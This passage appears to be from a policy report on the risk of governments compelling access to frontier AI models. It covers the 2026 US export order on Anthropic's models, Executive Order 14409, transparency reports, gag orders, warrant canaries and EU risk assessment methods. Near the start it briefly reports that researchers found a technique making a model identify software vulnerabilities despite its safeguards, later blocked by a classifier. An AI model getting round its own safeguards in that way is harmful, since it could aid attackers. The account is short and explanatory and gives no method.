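Anthropic promised the government more access to its models while getting the June export order lifted. The company had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards for public use. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing.

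The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that the ban on foreign users can extend to "deemed exports", in which a customer's foreign employees or contractors use the model, even indirectly. Anthropic disabled both models that day to comply.

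Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the department cleared Mythos on 26 June for more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

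Anthropic also says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the government restricted a major product on weak technical evidence, which suggests a low threshold for using its powers. But the claim about other models is Anthropic's own assessment, and the government may have had other reasons it did not disclose.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to inform it of malicious activity. Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’* quotes the letter from Reuters. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing. *Anthropic Export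 Controls*, published by the AZB, a small news site, reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

This early access is at level 2, and it is debatable whether the government compelled it. Anthropic had let agencies test its models for nearly two years, and it presents the new terms partly as a continuation of that work. But it promised the early access on the day the government lifted a ban on its two newest products, when the government could still reimpose the ban. The case therefore belongs only in a count that includes access given under pressure.

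OpenAI received similar but milder treatment. At the government's request, it launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. The administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that OpenAI had objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

*America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Rozenshtein's wider conclusion from the export order that the government has enormous power over frontier AI as a national-security asset but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. This makes the risk harder to rate, because no published standard sets out what would trigger the next order.

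### The voluntary framework of Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the export order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which sets up a process for giving the government access to models before release. Agencies first develop classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then uses these tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

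The order does not specify the form of access. Queries through the developer's systems would be level 2, but the wording could also cover inspection of the weights or a copy. The order requires appropriate protection for confidentiality and intellectual property and against insiders, but does not define what is appropriate. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants may also face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data, which would be level 1.

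The agreed framework might settle the level, but the administration has kept it secret. In early August, an official confirmed that it was complete and that the White House would discuss it with companies, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner listed the open questions, including whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could bring a developer into conflict with a European demand for access.

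Participation is formally voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that events have made this assurance meaningless. The government shut down Anthropic's models ten days after the order, and OpenAI accepted a limited launch two weeks after that. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

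A commentary in Just Security takes the opposite view of the order's legal force, arguing that the president could not have imposed licensing without a statute and that courts would immediately block any attempt. This is persuasive about the order but less so about the administration's conduct. The export directive relied on an existing statute, and Anthropic complied the same day and negotiated. Courts offer little protection to a company that would rather settle than go weeks without its main product.

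It is also unclear how voluntary the May 2026 testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI were, and the same is true of the reported request to Meta. No explicit threat is known in any of these cases, so they belong only in a count that includes possible pressure.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes commitments to internal controls, independent outside audits and board oversight. None of these gives the government itself access to a model.

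### Weights that developers place on government systems

The closest known events to level 4 access are voluntary. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would deploy one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists from the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the model. This would put the weights on the laboratory's own machine, but OpenAI did not explain in the announcement whether technical controls would prevent laboratory staff from copying them.

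Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to deploy a model on classified networks. It did so partly through Amazon's cloud for classified work, so a contractor, rather than the government, might hold that copy of the model.

These placements are not compulsion, because the developers sought the business and could have declined it and lost only a sale. They still affect the rating. A state that already holds a usable copy has less need to demand one. But if the developer later withdraws, the state can keep the copy running or order the developer not to remove it, without having to obtain the weights. Supplying the weights once may also weaken the developer's grounds for refusing a DPA order.

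The Pentagon dispute shows why such a copy might not be enough. According to the D.C. Circuit, the restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested. Running the same weights on a government server would not have removed those restrictions. To get an unrestricted model, the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic's help, or readable weights and engineers able to retrain them. A state with level 2 access therefore still has a motive to seek level 4.

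More placements of AI models in national security agencies are likely. In June 2026 Trump directed these agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Demands outside the United States

China has the broadest known system of compulsory access below level 4. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing companies' models with batches of questions to check their political answers. This amounts to level 2 access for the developer's home state. Such access is routine, and the internet regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. A rater should put the likelihood of level 2 access for a Chinese public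 chatbot close to 100 per cent.

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected and how it used that data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the answer completely insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. It had issued a similar order against OpenAI in March 2023, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month.

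A French case came closer to a demand for a proprietary model. In July 2025 the social network X, by then owned by xAI, said that prosecutors had asked for access to its recommendation algorithm and that it had refused. The prosecutors were investigating suspected manipulation of the algorithm, and later widened the inquiry to include xAI's chatbot Grok. In February 2026 police searched X's offices in Paris. There is no public indication that they sought or took Grok's weights. The case does not count as a demand for a frontier model, but it shows that a host state may search a company's offices after the company refuses a demand.

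The European Commission's demands to OpenAI, Anthropic and others in 2026 have all been for information. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models before release, but the developers agreed to the testing.

### The coded record

The table lists the main demands for access. It is certainly incomplete at level 1, because regulators often send questions that never become public. "Implied pressure" means that the state had recently used, or appeared ready to use, a power against a developer, but made no known explicit threat.

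| Date | State and developer | Level sought | Authority | Form | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From August 2023 | China; public chatbots | 1 and 2 | Rules on generative AI | Order | Obtained |
| October 2023 to January 2025 | US; developers of the largest models | 1 | DPA | Order | Obtained at least in part, then revoked |
| January 2025 | Italy; DeepSeek | 1 | Data protection law | Order | Not obtained |
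| February 2026 | US; Anthropic, for wider use | 2 | DPA | Threat | Not obtained |
| February 2026 | US; Anthropic, for service during the phase-out | 2 | None named | Threat | Obtained, but already offered |
| May 2026 | US; Google, Microsoft and xAI | 2 | None | Request, possible implied pressure | Agreed |
| June 2026 | US; developers of covered frontier models | At least 2 | Executive Order 14409 | Request, possible implied pressure | Participation not public |
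| June 2026 | US; Anthropic, for early access | 2 | None named | Implied pressure from export controls | Promised |
| August to November 2026 | EU; OpenAI, Anthropic and others | 1 | AI Act | Order | Replies not published |

The known restrictions form a separate list.

| Date | State and developer | Restriction | Form | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Italy; OpenAI | Stop processing Italians' data | Order | ChatGPT offline for about a month |
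| January 2025 | Italy; DeepSeek | Stop processing Italians' data | Order | App withdrawn from Italian stores |
| March 2026 | US; Anthropic | Exclusion from Pentagon systems and contract work | Order | One designation set aside, one upheld |
| June 2026 | US; Anthropic | Export licence for Mythos and Fable | Order | Both models disabled, lifted after 18 days |
| June 2026 | US; OpenAI | Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | Request | Accepted, broad launch approved in July |

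The number of cases at level 2 or above between American developers and the US government depends almost entirely on what a rater counts. There are none if the rater counts only formal orders, two if explicit threats are included, and five if implied pressure is included as well. Mistakenly adding the three US restrictions would raise the total to eight. Under any of these rules, there are no known cases of compelled access at level 3, 4 or 5.

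| Counting rule, US cases only | Demands at level 2 or above | Access obtained | Known access at levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal orders | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Orders and explicit threats | 2 | 1, already offered | 0 |
| Orders, explicit threats and implied pressure | 5 | 3, including one promise | 0 |

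## What transparency reports show and what silence shows

Many technology companies publish transparency reports, which count the demands for data they receive from governments. The reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have no category for model weights. A rater who finds nothing about weights in them has learned very little, because a demand for weights would probably not appear there even if a government had made one.

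### The latest figures

The companies sort requests into similar categories. A non-content request seeks details such as a user's name, email address or payment records, usually through a subpoena. A content request seeks what the user typed and what the model replied, usually through a search warrant in the United States. Police make emergency requests when they believe someone may die or be seriously injured, and the company may answer without legal process. Anthropic also counts preservation requests, in which an agency asks it to keep data until a subpoena or warrant arrives.

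OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has the newest totals, for January to June 2026, but gives only the number of requests received. For July to December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also published the number they answered. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* covers the same half-year and separates consumers from enterprise customers (organisations that buy its cloud services).

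| Company and period | Category | Received | Led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Non-content | 620 | Not given |
| | Content | 146 | Not given |
| | Emergency | 28 | Not given |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | Non-content | 224 | 146 |
| | Content | 75 | 62 |
| | Emergency | 10 | 1 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | Non-content | 20 | 7 |
| | Content | 2 | 2 |
| | Emergency | 0 | 0 |
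| | Preservation | 7 | Not applicable |
| Microsoft, July–December 2025 | Consumer, all types | 27,412 | About 18,200 |
| | Enterprise, all types | 190 | 94 |

In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in 209 of 309 cases, or 68 per cent. Excluding preservation requests, Anthropic did so in 9 of 22, or 41 per cent. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) still listed the report containing Anthropic's figures as its newest, although the same page had figures on banned accounts up to June.

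Google's *Transparency Report* gives half-yearly totals of government requests for data and the share that led to some disclosure. These totals cover Gmail, YouTube and its other services together, so they show nothing specific to Gemini. They were already large a decade ago. Business Standard's *Government requests for Google data hits record high* reports 40,677 requests for the second half of 2015, with some data disclosed in 64 per cent of cases.

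Google attributed that record to growing use of its services. The same cause probably explains much of the rise at OpenAI, which received 71 requests in the second half of 2024 and 794 in the first half of 2026. A rater should not raise the estimated risk of compelled access to weights because of this increase. When a chatbot has more users, the police have more suspects to ask about, but a defence ministry has no new reason to want the model.

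### Demands that the reports leave out

All four companies define the requests they count as requests about users or customers. Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs*, for instance, defines one as a government agency's request for information about someone who uses Google services. OpenAI (2026) limits its policy for officials in the same way, and Anthropic says its own covers information about customers and end users. A subpoena for a developer's source code, a warrant for its weights or an order under the Defense Production Act would fall outside these definitions.

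Two public demands from 2026 show how much transparency reports leave out. The June export order to Anthropic did not seek user data, so it fits none of the company's categories. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) describes a large investigation into how OpenAI's chatbot behaves. A subpoena for company documents is a level 1 demand, but OpenAI's table has no row for one.

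Microsoft's enterprise figures come closest to covering weights. If a developer stores its weights on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, they are customer content, and a warrant served on Microsoft for them would count as an enterprise request. Microsoft reports that none of its 94 enterprise disclosures in the second half of 2025 involved Azure content belonging to a commercial, public-sector or educational customer. So no law enforcement agency obtained weights stored this way through a demand to Microsoft in that period.

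That zero excludes national security orders and anything a government demanded directly from the developer. It may also exclude models that Microsoft sells under its own brand, because Microsoft might not treat their weights as a customer's data. Still, it is one of the few published zeros that could have been higher if a government had demanded weights. *Google User Data Requests* lists requests about enterprise cloud customers separately from the second half of 2019 onward, so a rater can make a similar check for developers that rent cloud computing from Google.

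None of the companies publishes a count of demands for encryption keys either. Microsoft says it gives no government its keys or the ability to break its encryption, but it does not say how often governments have asked.

### Why the disclosure rate does not carry over to weights

OpenAI's 68 per cent figure for user data requests would be a poor estimate of how often a developer would comply with a government demand for weights. Most user data requests come from police and prosecutors who want evidence about a particular person, under statutes that courts have interpreted thousands of times. A defence ministry that demanded weights would want the model's capabilities, and in the United States it would probably rely on the DPA, which no court has applied to such a demand.

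A developer's incentives also differ between requests for user data and demands for weights. Handing over one user's chats does a developer little harm, and its lawyers can predict what a judge will do if it refuses. Handing over weights could put its main asset at risk, but refusing the government on a matter of defence can cost it government business, which a police force whose subpoena fails cannot take away. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the General Services Administration removed the company from its government-wide contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service. The federal personnel office dropped Claude from its list of AI uses and added products from xAI and OpenAI.

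The reports contain some evidence about procedure. Microsoft rejected 20.6 per cent of requests for consumer data, and it says it always tries to send an agency to the enterprise customer instead of answering the request itself. A developer that stores weights with Microsoft would therefore probably hear about a demand, unless a gag order prevented Microsoft from passing it on.

### Reporting bands

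US law lets companies report national security demands only in numerical ranges. Under 50 U.S.C. § 1874, a company may, but does not have to, report in one of four formats. This applies when the company is barred from disclosing that it has received a national security letter, or an order or directive under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

| Width of band | Published | How the company counts | Period covered | Used by |
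|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Twice a year | Letters, FISA orders for content and other FISA orders separately | Letters: the last 180 days. FISA: 180 days ending at least 180 days before publication | – |
| 500 | Twice a year | As above | As above | Microsoft |
| 250 | Twice a year | One combined total | The last 180 days | OpenAI |
| 100 | Once a year | One combined total | One year ending at least a year before publication | Anthropic |

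The lowest band in every format starts at zero. OpenAI reported 0–249 demands for July to December 2025, so it may have received none or as many as 249. Anthropic reported 0–99 for the whole of 2024. A small number of orders can also affect many people. In the first half of 2025, Microsoft received between 0 and 499 FISA orders for content, which covered between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts.

A company that has never received such a demand is under no gag and can presumably say that it has received none. But a cautious company may use the band from the start so that a later switch from "none" reveals nothing. A band therefore does not establish that OpenAI or Anthropic has received a demand. Companies that do receive demands have little freedom to publish more exact figures. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish precise figures, including zeros for particular kinds of order, and a federal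 appeals court ruled against it in 2023.

Even exact figures would help little in assessing compelled access to model weights. Section 1873 of the U.S. Code defines national security letters as requests under four statutes covering communications, financial and consumer credit records. FISA orders mostly concern communications, although a secret physical search could in principle obtain a stored file. The figures would not include orders under the Defense Production Act.

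The government publishes its own totals every April for the previous calendar year. They include the number of national security letters and FISA orders, but they combine all recipients, so a rater cannot tell whether any went to an AI developer.

### The 540-day delay

Section 1874 contains a longer delay for new products. A company that receives its first FISA order about a product must wait 540 days before including that order in a report. The delay applies only to the 1,000 and 500 formats, and it does not cover "an enhancement to or iteration of" a product that is already publicly available.

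Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI received a FISA order about GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, the day the model's limited launch began. The earliest date OpenAI could include the order in a published band would depend on the reporting format and on whether the model counted as a new product.

| Format | Status of the model | Earliest publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 500 | New product | 18 December 2027 |
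| 1,000 or 500 | Iteration of an existing product | 27 December 2026, in a report for the half-year to 30 June |
| 250 | Either | Early July 2026, in a report for the half-year to 30 June |
| 100 | Either | 31 December 2027, in a report for calendar year 2026 |

GPT-5.6 is probably an iteration, since people use it through ChatGPT and other services that already existed. OpenAI also reports in the 250 format. The 540-day delay therefore probably hides nothing about this model, unless OpenAI changes its format and the government successfully argues that the model is new. The delay would matter more if a company that reports in bands of 500 released something like a separate device or an unfamiliar kind of agent service.

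Anthropic's choice of format has a larger effect. It released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and a report in the 100 format that covers that month cannot appear until 31 December 2027, 570 days later. An order received on the first day of a calendar year would not appear in such a report for almost two years. Even then, the published figure would probably be 0–99 again, since one order does not move a company out of the lowest band.

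### Gag orders and how they end

In an ordinary US criminal case, a judge can issue a gag order forbidding a provider of communications or computing services from telling anyone about a demand for a customer's data, for as long as the judge considers appropriate. Under Justice Department policy since 2017, prosecutors should request a year or less in most cases. Microsoft received 1,823 of these orders in the second half of 2025, attached to 32 per cent of the US demands it received. It includes gagged demands in its totals and notifies the customer once the order expires. A developer might therefore learn of a warrant for its cloud-hosted weights a year after investigators obtained them.

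With a national security letter, the FBI can impose the gag itself by certifying that disclosure might cause harm, such as endangering national security or somebody's life. If the recipient objects, the government has 30 days to ask a court to uphold the gag. The FBI also reviews old gags periodically and tells the company when one has ended, but this process can take years. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, received a national security letter in February 2013 and could not reveal it until January 2017, although the FBI had withdrawn the letter within months.

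FISA gag orders have no such review. Microsoft says current law forbids recipients from ever disclosing that a FISA order exists. The main exception is in section 1874, which allows the government and a company to agree on some other form of publication.

In Britain, official confirmation of Apple's notice came 21 months after the first press reports, and only because a tribunal ruled on it. For some other demands under the Investigatory Powers Act, regulations allow companies to publish totals only in ranges of 500, and only after six months.

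The US government's more likely routes to a developer's own weights come with weaker secrecy requirements. Federal rules generally don't forbid the recipient of a grand jury subpoena from talking about it, and the Defense Production Act has no general ban on companies disclosing the orders they receive. The government could classify an order, in which case employees with security clearances would risk prosecution if they revealed it. Otherwise a developer could go public, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. A company that chose to comply might prefer to say nothing, so companies that resist are probably overrepresented among public cases.

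### Cloudflare's list of things it has never done

Some companies publish a statement that a certain kind of event has never happened. Cloudflare (2026) has the best-known example, a list of six things it had never done as of 11 June 2026:

- given its own or its customers' encryption or authentication keys to anyone;
- installed law enforcement software or equipment on its network;
- given a law enforcement organisation a feed of customers' content crossing its network;
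- modified customers' content at the request of law enforcement or another third party;
- changed, at such a request, where its answers to domain-name lookups send people;
- weakened or subverted its encryption at such a request.

It also promises to exhaust all legal remedies if anyone asks it to do any of these things. Cloudflare explained in an earlier post that the list is meant to resist pressure to make small, quiet concessions that erode the company's values.

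"Anyone" in the first statement includes a foreign ministry, a court and an intelligence agency. The second and third statements mention only law enforcement, so equipment installed for an intelligence agency with no police powers might not contradict them. All six concern things Cloudflare has done, so they are evidence about access but not about attempts. Cloudflare could have received and defeated a demand for its keys without having to change the list.

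No AI developer is known to publish a comparable statement about weights. Neither OpenAI's transparency page nor Anthropic's contains one. This should not alarm a rater, since a developer that has placed models on government systems might be unable to make even the simplest version of that statement truthfully. It would have to limit its claim to compelled access, and its lawyers might not want to take a public position on whether a particular agreement was voluntary.

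A developer could give customers useful information by stating, "As of 1 December 2026, no government has obtained a copy of our frontier model weights, or the keys to decrypt them, through an order or a threat to use its legal powers." Adding "or attempted to" would extend the statement to failed demands. Without the date, a reader could not tell whether the company still stands by the statement or has forgotten to delete it.

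### Warrant canaries

Such a statement is a warrant canary if the company intends to remove it when it stops being true. The name comes from the canaries that miners used to detect poisonous gas. Cloudflare's *What is a warrant canary?* gives the example of a library sign that read "The FBI has not been here", whose removal would imply that agents had looked at readers' records. The company never announces the secret demand, but regular readers notice that the statement is gone.

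The Mac Observer calls the warrant canary "kind of a loophole", but it is uncertain whether it works. The argument for it is that a government may be able to forbid a company to speak, but the First Amendment makes it much harder to force the company to publish a falsehood. The government could answer that removing the statement to reveal a secret order is itself a disclosure. No US court is known to have settled the question. Australia has closed the loophole for one kind of demand by making it an offence to disclose the existence or non-existence of a warrant for a journalist's phone and internet records. A company that has received a secret demand may therefore leave its canary up on legal advice, and readers would not know about the demand.

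Companies also remove canaries for reasons other than secret orders. Slashdot's *Cloudflare Expands Its Government Warrant Canaries* recorded that in February 2019 Cloudflare's list still included a statement that it had never dropped a customer or taken down content because of political pressure. Starzak and Paine's *First Half 2019 Transparency Report and an Update on a Warrant Canary* explained that the company removed the statement later that year because it had ended service to the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, in 2017 and to 8chan, a message board, in August 2019. The statement had stayed up for well over a year after the first of those decisions, so a canary that is still posted may no longer be true.

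Silent Circle, which sold encrypted phones, removed its warrant canary in 2016 and called this a business decision, but outsiders could not check that explanation. That year Riseup, an email provider used by activists, failed to renew its canary on time. In February 2017 it disclosed that it had complied with two sealed FBI warrants. A missing canary is a reason to ask the company questions and look for other evidence, but it is too ambiguous to count as a demand in the track record.

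### A checklist for an empty record

Four questions help a rater decide what an empty record is worth.

1. Was there a duty or a promise to report? No US law requires a developer to publish a transparency report. EU law does require online platforms to report on orders from national authorities, but only on those about illegal content or particular users. A company that is selling shares must disclose material events, a category that might include a large public demand for weights.
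2. Would the record have counted this kind of demand? A zero under "content requests" has no bearing on weights. The rater should read the definitions before the figures.
3. Could the company lawfully speak? The answer depends on the power used, so the same silence can be informative about one route to the weights and worthless about another.
4. How long was the company exposed? Only time when it held frontier weights and was also reporting should count. Anthropic's four published reports cover January 2024 to December 2025, or two developer-years.

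The table applies these questions to the records above, for an order that gives a government a copy of the weights.

| Record | Duty or promise | Counts weights | Free to speak | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's request reports | Voluntary commitment | No | Only in bands for FISA orders and national security letters | Two years |
| Microsoft's figure for Azure content | Voluntary commitment | Only weights held as a customer's files | Yes, as a total | Six months per report |
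| US national security bands | None | No, except perhaps in a FISA search | Only in bands | Varies by company |
| Cloudflare's statement on keys | Voluntary promise | No, but covers keys | Doubtful under a gag | Since 2013 |
| Anthropic's prospectus | Legal duty, if material | Yes, if material | Not under a gag | Up to the filing date |

If a record fails the second question, the estimate should stay where it was, however many years the record covers. If it passes all four, the estimate should fall by an amount that depends on how likely a demand would have been to appear in the record. The absence of any known DPA order for weights is modest evidence that the US government has not issued one, because a developer could usually reveal such an order and Anthropic publicised a lesser threat within days. The absence of any known demand in China is very weak evidence that none has been made, because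 a developer there could not announce one as freely.

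## How European rules rate government access when past requests are few

Since 2020, EU law has required companies that send personal data out of the European Union to assess whether a foreign state could obtain it, even when they have few or no past government demands to examine. Regulators and lawyers have argued at length over how much an absence of past requests proves. A rater can use much of this procedure for model weights, although it was not designed for them.

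### Why the Schrems II judgment required an assessment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company send personal data abroad only if the data stay protected there. Many companies rely on standard contractual clauses, a model contract written by the European Commission in which the recipient promises that protection, but the contract does not bind the recipient's government. In *Schrems II* (July 2020), the Court of Justice of the EU struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement many companies used for transfers to the United States, because US surveillance law went further than EU law allows and gave Europeans no effective remedy. SCL's *The 2021 EU SCCs* (2022) explains that the court upheld the standard clauses on condition that the exporter verifies the protection case by case before the transfer. The *Draft practical guide transfer impact assessment* (2024) from CNIL,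 the French data protection authority, calls this check a transfer impact assessment and notes that exporters must also suspend a transfer if the recipient can no longer keep its promises.

### A transfer impact assessment, step by step

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, set out a six-step method in its *Recommendations 01/2020* (2021). Suppose a Belgian hospital wants to send patient letters to a transcription company in State X.

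1. The hospital records the transfer, including any subcontractor to which the company passes the letters.
2. It identifies the legal tool it relies on, here the standard clauses. If the Commission had formally found State X's protection adequate, the hospital could stop at this point.
3. It assesses whether State X's laws and practices would prevent the company from keeping its promises.
4. If they would, it looks for supplementary measures, such as encryption.
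5. It completes any formalities those measures require, which may include asking a regulator for approval.
6. It repeats the assessment at intervals. Thomas Helbing's *EU Standard Contractual Clauses and Transfer Impact Assessment*, a lawyer's guide, recommends doing so within 24 months as a rule, and sooner if there is a specific reason.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step. Suppose State X's security service may demand any company's files without going to a court. The hospital has three options under the Board's final text. It can abandon the transfer or add measures that keep the files out of the service's reach. It can also go ahead without extra measures if it has no reason to believe the service will apply the law to this company and these data, and can document why.

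The Board accepts encryption as an effective measure when the exporter alone holds the keys, as with a backup that nobody abroad needs to read. It could find no effective technical measure for a cloud provider that has to process readable data in a country whose authorities have excessive powers. A transcription company has the same problem because it must read letters to transcribe them. Hildén (2021), in *Mitigating the risk of US surveillance for public sector services*, studied Dutch and Swedish public bodies with this problem and concluded that it appeared unsolvable, although some remedies could reduce it.

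### Clause 14 and the footnote on past requests

The Commission adopted new standard clauses in June 2021, in Decision 2021/914. Under Clause 14, both parties warrant that they have "no reason to believe" local laws and practices will stop the importer from keeping its promises. They must consider the circumstances of the transfer, the destination's laws and practices, and any added safeguards. They must write this assessment down and show it to a regulator on request. If the importer later has reason to doubt the warranty, for example because it receives a disclosure request, it must tell the exporter, which must then find a remedy or suspend the transfer.

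A footnote to the clause sets the conditions under which the parties may count past requests, or their absence:

- The record covers a sufficiently representative period.
- The importer has kept its records continuously, a senior manager has certified them, and the law allows the importer to share them.
- Other relevant, objective evidence supports the conclusion.
- Reliable outside information, such as case law, oversight reports or requests to other companies in the sector, corroborates the record and does not contradict it.

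The Commission did not specify how many years a representative period should cover. If the transcription company has operated for ten years but started handling medical letters last year, only one year of its record is clearly relevant.

The conditions matter partly because both parties usually want the transfer to go ahead. The importer supplies much of the information and may lose a customer if the assessment goes badly. Outside corroboration limits the effect of that incentive, and a rater should ask for it whenever a company that wants a low rating supplies the evidence.

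### What an importer's record can prove

The European Data Protection Board's draft of November 2020 seemed to rule out all use of practical experience, according to Bird & Bird's *Replacement Standard Contractual Clauses (SCCs)*. But the final version, adopted two weeks after the new standard contractual clauses, lets exporters consider the importer's experience, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2021).

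The Board still says that an absence of past requests can never be decisive by itself. It counts only together with other sources, and only if the destination country's law lets the importer reveal whether it has received any.

The record also omits access that does not go through the importer. If an agency copies data from a cable, the importer can truthfully report that it has received no requests. Similarly, an agency with a British equipment interference warrant might copy model weights without the host's knowledge. A host's record of no requests is therefore weaker evidence of low risk when the state has such powers.

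The Board prefers statements from people with some independence inside the company, such as internal auditors, and statements that make the importer liable if they are false. It also describes a stricter warrant canary than companies usually publish. The importer would cryptographically sign a message, for example at least every 24 hours, confirming that it had received no order. Someone outside the destination state could hold one of the signing keys, which would make it harder for that state to force a false message. A developer could use this arrangement for its weights, although the legal uncertainty about canaries would remain.

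### Rosenthal's calculation

Clause 14 leads to a yes-or-no conclusion, but David Rosenthal, a Swiss lawyer, developed a method for estimating the likelihood of foreign access as a number. His paper for the law firm VISCHER, *Swiss banks in the cloud* (2021), traces the method to 2019, when a large Swiss bank wanted to know whether it could use a foreign cloud without breaching banking secrecy. Rosenthal published the method as a free spreadsheet in August 2020. Switzerland is outside the EU, but Swiss organisations face much the same question about foreign access.

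The method divides access into 19 conditions. In outline, a user estimates how many times a foreign authority will want the data and be unable to get them by ordinary means. The user then estimates the chance that each remaining obstacle fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiplies the number of cases by these chances. As an invented example, suppose an authority will want a canton's files in two cases over five years. In each case, there is a 25 per cent chance that ordinary legal cooperation won't satisfy it, a 20 per cent chance that it then turns to the cloud provider, a 20 per cent chance that the provider can reach readable files and a 40 per cent chance that a court enforces the demand. The result is 2 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.008, or a chance of about 0.8 per cent over five years.

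*Einsatz von Cloud-Lösungen in der kantonalen Verwaltung (Microsoft 365), Zulassung* (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, 2022) provides a real example close to this size. In it, Zurich's cantonal government approved Microsoft's online office software. Specialists from the IT office, the prosecutor's office, the tax office, the state chancellery and the police made the estimates in a workshop. They used federal figures on American requests for legal assistance, and officials' experience of requests that Switzerland had rejected or that US authorities had never submitted. They also considered encryption whose keys only the canton would hold.

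The government reported an estimated 0.74 per cent chance of successful foreign access to data from the canton's case-management systems over five years. It also reported that the chance of at least one access would take 1,552 years to reach 90 per cent. This follows from the first figure because 0.9926ⁿ, the chance of avoiding access for *n* five-year periods, falls to 10 per cent after about 310 periods. For ordinary office data, the figures were 0.95 per cent and 1,206 years.

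The long waiting time adds no evidence and may make the estimate look safer than it is, because it depends on American law and politics staying the same for longer than the United States has existed. A rater should report the five-year figure without the waiting time.

The canton's supporting evidence is also weaker than its precision suggests. Microsoft told the canton that it had never disclosed a European public-sector customer's data, and Rosenthal co-wrote the memorandum that documents the result. The cantonal government says the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) adopted the method, but IAPP's *Transfer Impact Assessment Templates* says the association endorses none of the templates it hosts.

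Errors also compound when a method multiplies many guesses. If workshop participants set each of five probabilities a third too low, the product is (2/3)⁵, or about 13 per cent, of the right answer. Small errors in the same direction are quite likely when the participants hope to approve the project.

The multiplication is also wrong if one political change weakens several obstacles at once. Rosenthal (2025), in *How to deal with US cloud risks in times of Trump*, responded to such worries by adding four scenarios to the spreadsheet. The user gives each scenario a probability, runs the whole calculation for each, and takes the weighted average of the results.

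Averaging each safeguard's chance of failure across scenarios before combining them can greatly understate the risk. In a simplified example, four safeguards protect a file and fail independently within each of two scenarios. In a stable period, which has a 90 per cent probability, each has a 10 per cent chance of failing, so all four fail with a probability of 0.01 per cent. In a crisis, which has a 10 per cent probability, each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, so all four fail with a probability of 6.25 per cent. The weighted result is about 0.63 per cent, almost all of it from the crisis. If the rater instead averages each safeguard across the two scenarios first, each has a 14 per cent chance of failing, and the product is only 0.04 per cent.

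Rosenthal reports that, with the right measures, his own method generally gives a probability of government access below 1.5 per cent over five years for the United States and some comparable countries. Testing such a figure against outcomes would require observing many organisations for a long time. *'Small chance' of U.S. government accessing European data under CLOUD Act*, from the Dutch government body NCSC, reports similar advice from the law firm Greenberg Traurig that access under the Act was conceivable but very unlikely in practice.

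### Regulators who rejected likelihood

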